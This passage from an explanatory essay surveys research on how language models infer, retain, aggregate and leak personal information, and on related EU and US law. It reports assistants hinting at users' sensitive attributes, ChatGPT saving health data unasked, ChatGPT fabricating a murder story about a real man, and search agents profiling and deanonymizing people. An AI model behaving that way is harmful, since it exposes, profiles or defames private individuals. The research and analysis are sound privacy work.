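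This is another completion test, so it can't rule out paraphrased recall. The test also covered only an eighth of the comments, and the researchers couldn't run it on the two Claude models.

The prompts and labels give better reasons to doubt that memory explains the results. The standard prompt contained dates and comments but no username, so to answer from memory, a model would have had to recognise the author from the comments and then recall a fact about that person. Models are often poor at naming a person from a description. The researchers also inferred many of the labels themselves, so no web page may ever have stated them.

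Invented people provide a cleaner test, because a model can't have retained anything about them. Staab and colleagues wrote 525 artificial examples with the help of chatbots, and GPT-4 got 73.7% of them right. GPT-4 also received the question that each invented person was answering, which made the format a little easier in one respect.

### Three hundred people who don't exist

Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, extended this approach to an artificial forum called SynthPAI. They created 300 invented people, each with a writing style and values for the same eight attributes, and had language models write comments in character. They told the models to reflect the person's background strongly without stating the attributes outright. The forum contains 7,823 comments in 103 discussions. When 40 people tried to tell these comments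 from real Reddit comments, they were right 51.9% of the time.

The researchers tested 18 models. GPT-4 again did best, at 76%, with Claude 3 Opus close behind. Accuracy was roughly 10% lower than on the real Reddit profiles, and the models ranked in much the same order. If GPT-4 had relied mainly on remembering real authors, its accuracy should have fallen sharply when the authors were fictional. Another explanation for the modest drop is that real people sometimes state their age or city plainly, while the invented people were not supposed to.

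SynthPAI has its own bias because GPT-4 wrote the profiles and the writing styles. The comments may reflect a language model's idea of how a 60-year-old or a plumber writes, and another language model could infer personal details more easily from those stereotypes than from the habits of real people. The dataset also includes only labels that a human verified and that matched the invented profile, so the 76%, like the 85.5%, leaves out people whose comments revealed nothing about them.

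Some models can hold this information temporarily in a recurrent state, a running numerical summary of the text they have processed. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (November 2026) describes an attacker who gets 0.174% of the numbers in a Qwen model's recurrent state but never sees the text. From these numbers alone, the attacker estimated the ages of SynthPAI's 300 authors to within five years 47.7% of the time, compared with 24.0% for always guessing the typical age. The model therefore held information about the authors' ages in a temporary state computed from their comments, while its weights stayed the same.

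### Text with fewer clues

Accuracy falls when nobody has selected the text for its clues. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) used podcast transcript samples of about 200 words. They gave models two sets of transcripts and asked whether the speakers were the same person, or whether they shared a sex, age group or accent. They scored the answers by equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common. A score of 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect.

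The two strongest models recognised the same speaker in different episodes with an error rate of 0.25 to 0.29. Their error rates were 0.38 and 0.42 for sex, and near chance for age. GPT-4 did much better on age with Reddit data, scoring 78.3%, but the tasks differ, and the age labels here were poor. Software assigned them by analysing the speakers' voices, and human listeners agreed with it on age only 64% of the time.

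Models can also be wrong in predictable ways. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged an author's age when the writing didn't fit the stereotype, and that their confidence was not a reliable sign of whether they were right. The paper used only three texts, so it can't show how often this happens. Someone could still lose a job if an employer believes a wrong inference, and checking the training data wouldn't reveal where the inference came from.

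### Hints in an assistant's replies

People increasingly let AI assistants write to others on their behalf. The assistant has information about its user in the prompt, and the person who receives the message can infer details it leaves out. Suppose Ines Varga's assistant books her a hotel for a conference. It doesn't mention epilepsy, but it asks for a taxi because she no longer drives, a room without a bathtub, and a seat away from flashing lights. The conference organiser could easily guess that she has epilepsy.

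*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with five current models. The researchers gave each model memories about an invented user, including records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial distress. The model then answered routine messages about hotels, meals, travel and meetings. The researchers scored only tasks that the model could complete properly without using the sensitive records. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each reply and guessed the attribute.

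As a control, they repeated the test without the sensitive records and subtracted the rate at which GPT-5.6 Luna still guessed the attribute. The table shows how often at least one of five replies named the attribute or allowed a correct first guess. The last two columns are for assistants that were also told not to overshare.

| Model | Named | Guessed | Named, with instruction | Guessed, with instruction |
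|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

With the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the attribute, but the recipient could still guess it in 21% of cases, or 25.2% with three guesses. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Without the instruction, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut how often it named the attribute from 18.1% to 4.9%, but how often the recipient could guess it fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

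Part of the gap between naming and guessing arises because the researchers counted a reply as naming an attribute only if it contained a word from a fixed list. For type 1 diabetes, the list includes "diabetes", "diabetic" and "T1D" but not "insulin", so a reply that mentions carrying insulin on a flight counts as a hint, though most readers would call it a disclosure. The word list misses it because, like an exact-match metric that misses a paraphrase, it checks wording rather than meaning.

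The rates would also be lower for a single message, because one revealing reply out of five is enough to count. For GPT-6.1 Sol with the instruction, the rate per reply could range from about 5%, if the five replies leak independently, to 21%, if either all five leak or none do.

### A profile for less than three dollars

A model with web search can find the text on its own. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 researchers who had recently published at a computer science conference and started with only their names and employers. They compared ordinary chat models, commercial research tools, human experts and their own search agent.

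Without web search, four of the five models got no facts right, and the fifth got no more than 7% right. Several models refused most of the requests, which makes their scores hard to interpret, but DeepSeek V3 never refused and still got every fact wrong. This control shows that the successful profiles below came almost entirely from the web, not from the models' weights.

| Who built the profile | Facts per person | Facts correct | Time per person |
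|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | 7.6 | 70.6% | 13 seconds |
| Search agent using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5 minutes |
| Search agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 21 minutes |
| Search agent using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The paper's summary reports over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but that price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes. The GPT-4o version met the time limit but refused 30% of the requests. In a profile of 96 facts, seven are false, and a reader doesn't know which. The human experts found far fewer facts but made no mistakes.

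Academics have unusually full public records, and most of the facts were about achievements, careers and online accounts. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds. The agent found an average of 68 facts about each volunteer, and the volunteers confirmed that 92% were correct. For one of them, it used the locations and prices in posts about cafes and restaurants to work out a weekly commute, where the family home was, and roughly how wealthy the person was, though none of the posts stated any of this. Instructing the models to refuse privacy-related requests blocked almost nothing.

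A stranger who searched for Ines Varga by name would find less, because only three pages mention her. But one of them is the newspaper article, so a single search could reveal her diagnosis.

### From an anonymous account to a name

Several inferences about an author can together identify them. Latanya Sweeney showed decades ago that a zip code, a birth date and a gender are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* and ask whether language models can now work out an account holder's name from their posts.

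Researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers also tried 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. The agent proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine correct, although they had no way to confirm this.

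In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they set the system to answer only if it was very confident, so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method that doesn't use language models found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues point out that these people were easy targets, because someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide. A test with less revealing text gave much lower rates. The researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users' film discussions into two halves and tried to match them using only the films mentioned in each half and the opinions about them. At 90% precision, they matched 8.5% of users overall, but the rate rose from 3.1% for users whose halves had one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more. The risk of being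 identified therefore depends heavily on what someone posts and how much. One post about a missed tram is unlikely to identify its author, but a few hundred such posts could be enough.

The results on real people may include some retention, unlike those on invented people. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their names, and a model could have trained on that link. Some models in the AgentDoxx experiment identified people even without web search.

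### Inferences that a product stores

An inference usually disappears when the conversation ends, unless the product saves it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what ChatGPT's memory feature had saved about real users. Eighty people obtained their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them to the researchers. The histories of 65 of them contained 2,050 memory entries in total.

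ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few that were worded differently. About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the law defines it, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't save such sensitive information unless the user asks, but 35% of the participants had health information in their saved memories.

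The researchers also classified 52% of the entries as psychological. Most of these were less intrusive than the label suggests. Nearly three-quarters recorded a desire, a category that covers ordinary preferences and goals as well as private hopes. But others were much more personal, such as one recording that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

Most entries restated what the user had written. GPT-4o compared each one with the user's history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is likely but not certain. The paper's summary reports that a higher share of memories, 84%, are grounded in what users wrote, but that figure is based on how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's history. An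 entry could score highly on this measure and still be false if it combined the user's words wrongly.

Suppose Ines asks ChatGPT whether night shifts are safe for someone who has seizures, and it saves "User has epilepsy", though she might have been asking about a patient. The entry would be in the product's memory store, not in the model's weights. Until Ines finds and deletes it, an assistant that uses it could pass on hints of the kind Huang and colleagues measured.

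### What deletion from the training data would change

A developer could train two models the same way but remove every document about Ines Varga from the training data of one. If the other model retained something about her in its weights, the two should behave differently.

When a colleague pastes in her unsigned post about a late handover, both models output "Probably a nurse". Both can find the newspaper article if they have web search, and both can use a saved memory about her epilepsy. None of these outputs is evidence that the first model retained anything about her. Deletion might help only to prevent a model from identifying her from an anonymous account, because the model could use retained facts to recognise her. Even then, the clues in her posts and the pages that a search can find would remain.

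Other remedies would do more. Ines could delete the posts that give her away if she could identify them. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that could help by linking each inferred attribute to the posts that support it. The newspaper could remove her name from the online article, and the developer could block answers about the health of private individuals.

If a stranger tells Ines that a chatbot revealed her epilepsy, she can't tell whether the diagnosis came from the model's weights, a web page, a saved memory or a good guess.

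## Which definition of retention fits which privacy harm?

An employer who reads in a chatbot's answer that Ines Varga has epilepsy may turn her down for a job, whether the chatbot got the diagnosis from its weights, from the newspaper's website or by guessing. Anyone measuring her exposure must first decide which outputs count as a leak, and that depends on the harm, because a thief needs every digit of her bank account number in the right order, while an employer needs only the gist of the newspaper's sentence about her epilepsy.

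### Five harms

| Harm | What it takes | Measure that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | An exact string, such as an account number | Exact match on that string alone, over many attempts | One wrong digit makes the number useless, but a thief can try again |
| Exposure of a diagnosis | The meaning, in any words | Paraphrased recall, compared with controls | "Yes, epilepsy" discloses as much as the newspaper's sentence |
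| Stalking | Several facts that lead to one person | Aggregation, with web search switched on | Ines's running club and night shifts together suggest where to find her, and when |
| Discrimination | A belief about someone, right or wrong | Attribute inference, with wrong guesses counted too | An employer can act on a suspicion that no document supports |
| Defamation | A false statement about a real person | How often the model makes false, damaging statements about named people | The falsehood may appear in no training document, which leaves nothing to match |

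Exact matching suits identity theft best, but the test should cover only the account number. Laboratories usually report matches on whole 50-token passages.

Controls matter more for some privacy harms than for others. A correctly guessed email address is as useful to a stranger as a memorized one, but a guessed diagnosis reveals nothing about Ines, although a careless stranger may still believe it. We can therefore fairly measure how far a model exposes her diagnosis by how much more often it names epilepsy for her than for comparable people.

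Testing only the model's weights would greatly understate the risk of stalking, because a stalker will use whatever tools the product offers. In the profiling experiment, nearly all the correct facts came from web search.

Some incidents belong in more than one row. Finding a pet's name with ChatGPT's research tool is aggregation, but it could also help an identity thief. Mireshghallah and Li also mention deadnames, the former names of transgender people, which are exact strings but cause harm because of what they reveal.

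### Where the research has gone

Mireshghallah and Li hold that researchers are too fixed on memorization. Their main evidence is the count of 1,322 papers, which they sorted into five kinds of incident:

| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A model reproduces its training data | 48.4% |
| A provider exposes users' chats, through a breach or through terms that users don't understand | 43.6% |
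| A model infers personal attributes | 5.8% |
| An assistant or agent passes on information it can access | 2.0% |
| A model with search gathers someone's scattered details | 0.2% |

The first two kinds make up 92% of the papers. The last kind accounts for about three papers in ten years, although it covers most of what a stalker would do.

These figures are approximate. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers, and its labels were right for 96% of a sample of 50. A 4% error rate across the whole collection would misplace about 53 papers, so the true number in the last row could easily be several times higher. The count also starts in 2016, before there were chatbots that search the web to study.

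The categories are also broad. The first includes membership inference, differential privacy, unlearning and the theft of whole models, so exact-match tests account for only part of the 48.4%. The second consists largely of work on encryption and on training or running models without collecting everyone's data in one place, which has little to do with memorization. So 92% of the research falls into these two categories, but a smaller share concerns memorization.

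They also argue that the danger of verbatim copying from a model's original training data is overrated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. They cite Carlini and colleagues for this. That is a little odd, because Carlini and colleagues' attack on GPT-2 recovered six people's usernames from a chat in a single training document. They are more worried about fine-tuning, where developers train repeatedly on small datasets. One study they cite found that fine-tuning raised memorization from at most 5% to between 60% and 75%.

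The criticism that research neglects privacy harms other than memorization is fair, because stalking, discrimination and defamation can all happen without a model reproducing a passage. But the number of papers on a harm doesn't show how often it occurs, and nobody has counted how many people lose jobs because a model inferred something about them and how many because it reproduced a memorized record.

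### The case for a narrow definition

Stout (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief for the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American think tank. Stout reserves "memorization" for word-for-word or nearly word-for-word reproduction of training text. On this view, the law should apply when a system discloses information about an identifiable person, and the possibility alone that the weights encode such information should not count as a violation.

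One practical argument is that a court can examine an output, while a claim about what billions of weights encode is much harder to prove. Another is that American federal law already works this way. HIPAA, the health privacy law, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It may apply if a hospital's chatbot discloses Ines's patient record, but it usually doesn't if a general-purpose chatbot repeats the same diagnosis from the newspaper.

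The third argument is that a model may be guessing when it states something about a person. A model that outputs "John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago" may only have combined a common name, a common profession and a big city. Stout warns that if the law treated every such sentence as a leak, developers would suppress useful outputs to avoid liability for records they never held. The tests on email addresses support this worry, because the models probably guessed many of the addresses they got right.

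The ICLE brief's evidence doesn't match the legal standard. The brief concedes that verbatim reproduction is "neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy risk", and it counts paraphrases and translations among the possible disclosures. But most of its evidence that leaks are rare comes from attempts to reproduce training text, such as completion tests on ordinary passages, with rates of about 1% to 4% for recent large models. Stout notes that these tests don't directly show whether someone can extract sensitive personal information from a model, but still concludes that memorization of personal information is atypical. A low completion rate can't support that conclusion, because a model can answer questions about a fact without being able to recite any document that contains it.

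Some of the brief's details are also questionable. It puts the GPT-2 attack's success rate at 0.1%, which counts as failures all the outputs the researchers never checked. It also lists phone numbers as predictable text, although few prompts make one easy to guess.

Stout's approach does better with discrimination, because a rule about use can cover this harm without defining retention. The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates reports about a person's character or way of life that companies supply for decisions on jobs, credit or insurance. According to ICLE, the Act might apply if an AI system supplied such a report on Ines, and it wouldn't matter whether the system had retained the fact that she has epilepsy or inferred it.

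### The setting that a fact came from

HIPAA treats the hospital and the newspaper differently, which reflects an older idea about privacy. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Mireshghallah and Li list the theory's five parameters: who sends the information, whom it is about, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it is shared.

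Suppose Ines's neurologist sends her family doctor a confidential letter saying that Ines has epilepsy. That is ordinary medical care. Sending the same letter to her employer would be a serious breach of privacy, though only the recipient has changed. A chatbot that discloses her diagnosis makes it available to anyone who asks, without the condition that they keep it confidential.

Under this theory, verbatim copying is neither necessary nor sufficient for a privacy harm. A plumber who advertises a phone number wants strangers to have it, so a model that reproduces the advertisement word for word has done no harm. A model whose output to Ines's employer hints at her illness may have done considerable harm without reproducing any training sentence.

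Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) apply the theory to training data in *What Does It Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* They argue that a secret has no fixed form in language. People can word it in many ways, several people may properly share it, and whether a sentence reveals it depends on who is listening. Neither software that removes names and numbers nor a mathematical limit on each record's influence can account for this. They conclude that developers should train language models on text that people wrote for the public.

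That rule would keep a neurologist's letter, private emails and private chats out of a model. It wouldn't help Ines, because all three documents about her are public. She wrote the gardening post for other gardeners, and the race organisers published her age so that runners could compare times. The newspaper published its sentence about her epilepsy for the public, whatever she thought of it.

Contextual integrity is also much harder to measure than a match between two strings, because a tester has to know the norms of each setting and people disagree about them. Models have struggled with these judgements too. In a 2023 test that Mireshghallah and Li cite, GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57% of the time, though both models are now old.

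### Which inferences people accept

One way to learn the norms is to ask people. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories. Their software first extracted facts the user had stated, then drew conclusions that went beyond those facts and linked each conclusion to the messages it was based on.

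In their example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note, mentions waking up with a fever again, and offers to hand over a client's work that night. The software infers that the user may feel pressure to work while sick. It assigns this inference 78% confidence and 84% sensitivity, based on the parameters of contextual integrity.

The participants rated 215 inferences. On average, they reacted with more curiosity and interest than distress, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some of the uncomfortable inferences were wrong or distorted. Others were right, but the participant wanted them hidden or saw no good reason for the system to have them.

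Participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot's company making and using inferences about them, even if they described themselves as very concerned about privacy. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and other companies' apps using the same inferences. A measure of how accurately a model infers illness would give the same score in both cases.

The study had a small sample of eighteen people, all willing to share their chat histories with researchers. They also used the product, so they got something in return for what it inferred about them. Ines gets nothing when a colleague pastes her unsigned post into a chat window, so the participants' relaxed reactions are a poor guide to what she would accept.

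The two kinds of discomfort call for different remedies. Some participants wanted a misleading inference corrected or removed. Others didn't mind an accurate inference existing, as long as they could restrict who used it. Testing whether information is in the system can help only the first group.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy doesn't depend on wording. It compares two training runs that are identical except for one extra record, such as the newspaper article about Ines. If the resulting models are nearly indistinguishable, the one trained with the extra record can't have retained much from that record in particular.

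Formally, let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that differ by one record, and let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

The condition must also hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. ε limits how much one record can affect the result, and smaller values give more privacy. δ is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails. Developers usually meet the condition by capping how far each record can shift the weights at each training step, then adding random noise.

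This is a strong guarantee because the limit applies to every set of models. One such set contains all the models that output "epilepsy" when asked about Ines in Polish. Another contains all the models whose internal activity lets a decoder recover her diagnosis. The limit therefore holds without anyone having to predict which test might reveal the diagnosis.

Suppose that ε is 2 and δ is small enough to ignore. If models trained without the article would name epilepsy as Ines's illness once in 1,000 attempts on average, then models trained with it can do so at most about 7 times in 1,000:

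$$e^2 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx 0.0074$$

For a secret in a single document, differential privacy is the best definition available. It is related to counterfactual memorization, which measures after training how much difference a document made to the model. Differential privacy limits that difference in advance for every record, including unusual ones that an average would hide.

The limit weakens quickly when a fact appears in several records. For *k* records, the factor grows from *e*<sup>ε</sup> to *e*<sup>*k*ε</sup>, and δ also grows. If three newspapers carried the story about Ines, the factor would be about 403, which would allow the model to name her illness 40% of the time. With ten newspapers, it would be about 485 million, which would no longer limit how often the model could name it.

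These figures are upper bounds, and a model may leak far less, as one did in the experiment with invented medications. However, VaultGemma did complete some often-repeated passages.

A developer could instead treat everything about one person as a single record, but would then have to find every document that mentions Ines, including those that misspell her name or call her "the nurse from Tarn Valley". Grouping documents by author is easier, but it would protect the journalist who wrote the article rather than Ines.

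Differential privacy, by design, doesn't prevent inference from general knowledge. A model learns that the Supertram runs in Sheffield from thousands of documents, and removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Differential privacy lets the model keep such knowledge, since a model without it would be useless, and the model can then use it to draw inferences from an anonymous post. Monteiro and colleagues note that differential privacy can't fully address risks from inference and aggregation. Differential privacy also has no effect on what a chatbot finds through web search.

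### Are a model's weights personal data?

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights count as such information, Ines may be able to demand that a developer erase her diagnosis from the model. Otherwise, her rights cover only the training documents, the prompts and the outputs.

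Hamburg's data protection authority took the second view in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It argued that a language model contains no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and stores only mathematical relationships between them, so merely storing a model is not processing personal data. According to the paper, people can still demand access, correction or erasure for an AI system's inputs and outputs, and developers must still follow the law when they train on personal data.

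The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejected such a general rule in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions, both judged by the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

- The likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
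- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not, is insignificant too.

The Board's position fits the experiments better, because researchers have recovered phone numbers and the medications of fictional patients from models that store text exactly as Hamburg describes.

The second condition applies even when the output doesn't match a training document. A model that answers "Yes, epilepsy" could fail it even if it can't complete a single sentence of the article. The Board lists several attacks that a developer's tests may need to cover, including membership inference, reconstruction and regurgitation of training text. A low exact-match rate is therefore relevant evidence of anonymity, but it isn't enough by itself. The Board didn't say what probability counts as insignificant.

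A right to have the weights changed may also be hard to use. In tests of unlearning, details that were supposed to be forgotten have often remained in the model, so a developer could try in good faith to remove them and still fail.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of reforms called the Digital Omnibus. Part of it would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information that could identify someone would no longer necessarily have counted. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the member states rejected this change and agreed in October 2026 on a position that keeps the existing definition.

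The old definition still applies because none of this is law yet. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) predicts that the European Parliament will settle its position in February 2027, after which the EU institutions will have to negotiate.

Under the member states' text, pseudonymised data (data with names removed or replaced by codes) would not count as personal for a company that can't identify the people behind it. The experiments on anonymous accounts suggest that this test may be harder to pass than it sounds.

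Another proposed rule concerns sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in training data incidentally. According to KIberblick, a company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The rule combines two definitions of retention, because the deletion duty concerns what the system holds and the fallback concerns what comes out of it. An output filter might satisfy the fallback for a model behind a chat window, but probably not for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the data would go out with the weights.

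California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, goes further in one respect. It amended the state's privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. Stout's brief, from more than a year later, argues that California's law does not expressly treat model weights as personal information, but it doesn't discuss this amendment. Whether the amendment covers weights is open to dispute because it refers only to AI systems, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law concerns only business practices and outputs.

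The "capable of outputting" test is broad. It covers paraphrases and, read literally, may cover a model that can only guess an email address from someone's name. But the act excludes much publicly available information. A developer could argue that the newspaper had already made Ines's diagnosis public, and if that argument succeeded, the broad definition would not protect her.

### A true city and an invented murder

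Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It generated a false story that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder the third and received a prison sentence. But Agence Europe's *European NGO NOYB files complaint targeting ChatGPT for its defamatory results* reported that the story also contained real information, including the city where he was born.

On 20 March 2025 noyb (2025), a digital rights group in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. It accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR's accuracy principle and asked the authority to order the company to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results.

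A memorization test could not have caught the false accusation that Holmen killed his children, because nobody had written it and there was no training passage to match. A test of paraphrased recall would have counted the correct city as recalled but could not have scored the accusation. Even the correct city doesn't prove retention, because a model might guess it from a Norwegian name. The true details matter mainly because they make the story believable to someone who knows Holmen slightly.

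Stout would also treat such cases as matters of accuracy or defamation rather than memorization, which seems right. Treating the murder story as a leak would suggest removing Holmen's details from the training data, but a model that had retained nothing about him could still invent a crime. More true information might even make a false story less likely, so this is the only one of the five harms that less retention could make worse.

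ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes. noyb, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, argues that a small disclaimer doesn't excuse spreading false information. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, addresses the prior question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all. Their answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that test, Holmen has a good case because ChatGPT presented the murders as fact in answer to a plain question about him, though a short story that used his name might be different.

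No regulator has decided the complaint. Norway's authority passed it to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was leading the case by June 2025. noyb still listed it as pending twenty months after the filing.

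## How should an auditor find out what a model knows about a person?

A memorization rate describes a model's training data as a whole, but someone who wants a company to erase their data needs to know what the model can output about them in particular. A search engine can remove a web address that someone submits, whereas unlearning methods for language models need a list of facts to work on. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) presents WikiMem, a test that could produce such a list for one person at a time.

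### How WikiMem scores a fact

WikiMem is based on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts about people as properties and values, such as "occupation" and "nurse". Staufer kept 243 properties that Wikidata records for at least 100 people each, including blood type, spouse and criminal convictions. To test one fact about one person, a program takes these steps:

1. It writes the fact as a plain statement, such as "Ines Varga's medical condition is epilepsy", and adds ten paraphrases.
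2. It makes false versions of each statement by replacing the true value with up to 100 others, such as "asthma".
3. It calculates how probable the model finds each version, and corrects for what the name alone suggests.
4. It ranks the versions. The model passes on that wording if the true value comes first.

The memorization rate is the share of wordings on which the model passes. (Staufer calls the statements canaries, but nobody plants them in training data.)

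The correction in step 3 uses the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is lower for text that the model finds more probable. The score for a name *h* and a value *v* is

$$s(h,v) = \big[\text{NLL}(h_0,v) - \text{NLL}(h,v)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\text{NLL}(h_0,v) - \text{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

Here *h*₀ is a generic subject, "this person", and each *h̃* is a scrambled version of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. Staufer sets α to 1, which makes the generic terms cancel:

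$$s(h,v) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}\big[\text{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big] - \text{NLL}(h,v)$$

The ranking therefore depends on how much more probable a value is after the real name than after scrambled ones. Suppose a model gives "asthma" a probability of 4% after Ines's name and 5% after the scrambled names, while "epilepsy" gets 2% after her name and 0.5% after the scrambled ones. Asthma is more likely after her name, but epilepsy ranks higher because her real name makes it four times as probable.

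This correction can also exclude real retention. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that three current models reliably matched slightly misspelled names of public figures to the right person. If "Ines Vagra" also leads a model to give her diagnosis, WikiMem treats the diagnosis as something any similar name would suggest.

When the true value comes first, Staufer also measures the strength of the link. The lead Δ* is the gap between the true value's score and the best false one. A program works out the same kind of gap for every candidate, then uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those gaps:

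$$z^* = \frac{\Delta^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

### Well-known and lesser-known people

Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people from Wikidata, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. The measure of web presence combined Wikipedia page views, article length and the number of languages with an article. The test covered only five of the 243 properties: occupation, languages, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship.

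Llama 3.1 8B passed on 38.8% of the wordings for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known people. Random guessing among about 100 values would succeed roughly 1% of the time. The table shows results for the lesser-known people.

| Model | Memorization rate | People with no memorized fact, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 4.4% | 31 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.7% | 7 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.5% | 17 |
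| Qwen3 8B | 11.7% | 12 |
| Qwen3 30B | 18.3% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.5% | 23 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.9% | 46 |

The paper's results on model size are mixed, although it concludes that memorization increases with size. In three of the four model families, the largest model scored lower than a smaller one. Strength followed size more closely, rising from 2.73 in the smallest Pythia model to 3.77 in Llama 3.1 70B. Staufer also manually questioned an instruction-tuned version of Mistral Small about five lesser-known people and got only generalities, perhaps because its developer had filtered the training data.

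Even the lesser-known people have Wikidata entries, which Ines Varga doesn't, so none of these rates applies to her.

The rates also depend on how many wordings must succeed for a fact to pass. If one of the eleven is enough, Llama 3.1 8B's rate for well-known people rises from 38.8% to over 80%. That looser rule suits privacy audits better, but it also lets more facts pass by luck. If each wording had an independent 1% chance of succeeding by luck, a fact would pass that way about 10% of the time.

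In Staufer's tests, the rates fell in every model when a statement came with up to four true facts about the person. Wei and colleagues found the opposite with planted biographies, where attackers who knew more did better. This may be because Wei and colleagues' longer prompts repeated the training text, while Staufer's lists of facts were probably new to the models.

### Closed models and ordinary people

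WikiMem needs the probability of any sentence the auditor writes, but the interfaces to closed chat models at best give probabilities for the model's own output. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, therefore turned the test into a word-completion task called LMP2. They give the model a sentence such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" and tell it to correct the last word. For each fact, they try the first two characters of the true answer and 20 random beginnings, in up to five wordings, which makes about 105 requests. The value that comes up most often usually ranks first.

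A test of this method on eight models used 100 famous people and 100 invented names. In most models, answers about the famous people settled on one value much more clearly than answers about the invented names. But some models' answers also settled on wrong values, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a phone number.

A group of 303 European Union residents used LMP2 to check what GPT-4o associated with their own names. Each chose three facts from a list of 50. Participants judged 45% of the top answers correct, but the rate varied widely.

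| Fact | People who chose it | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |
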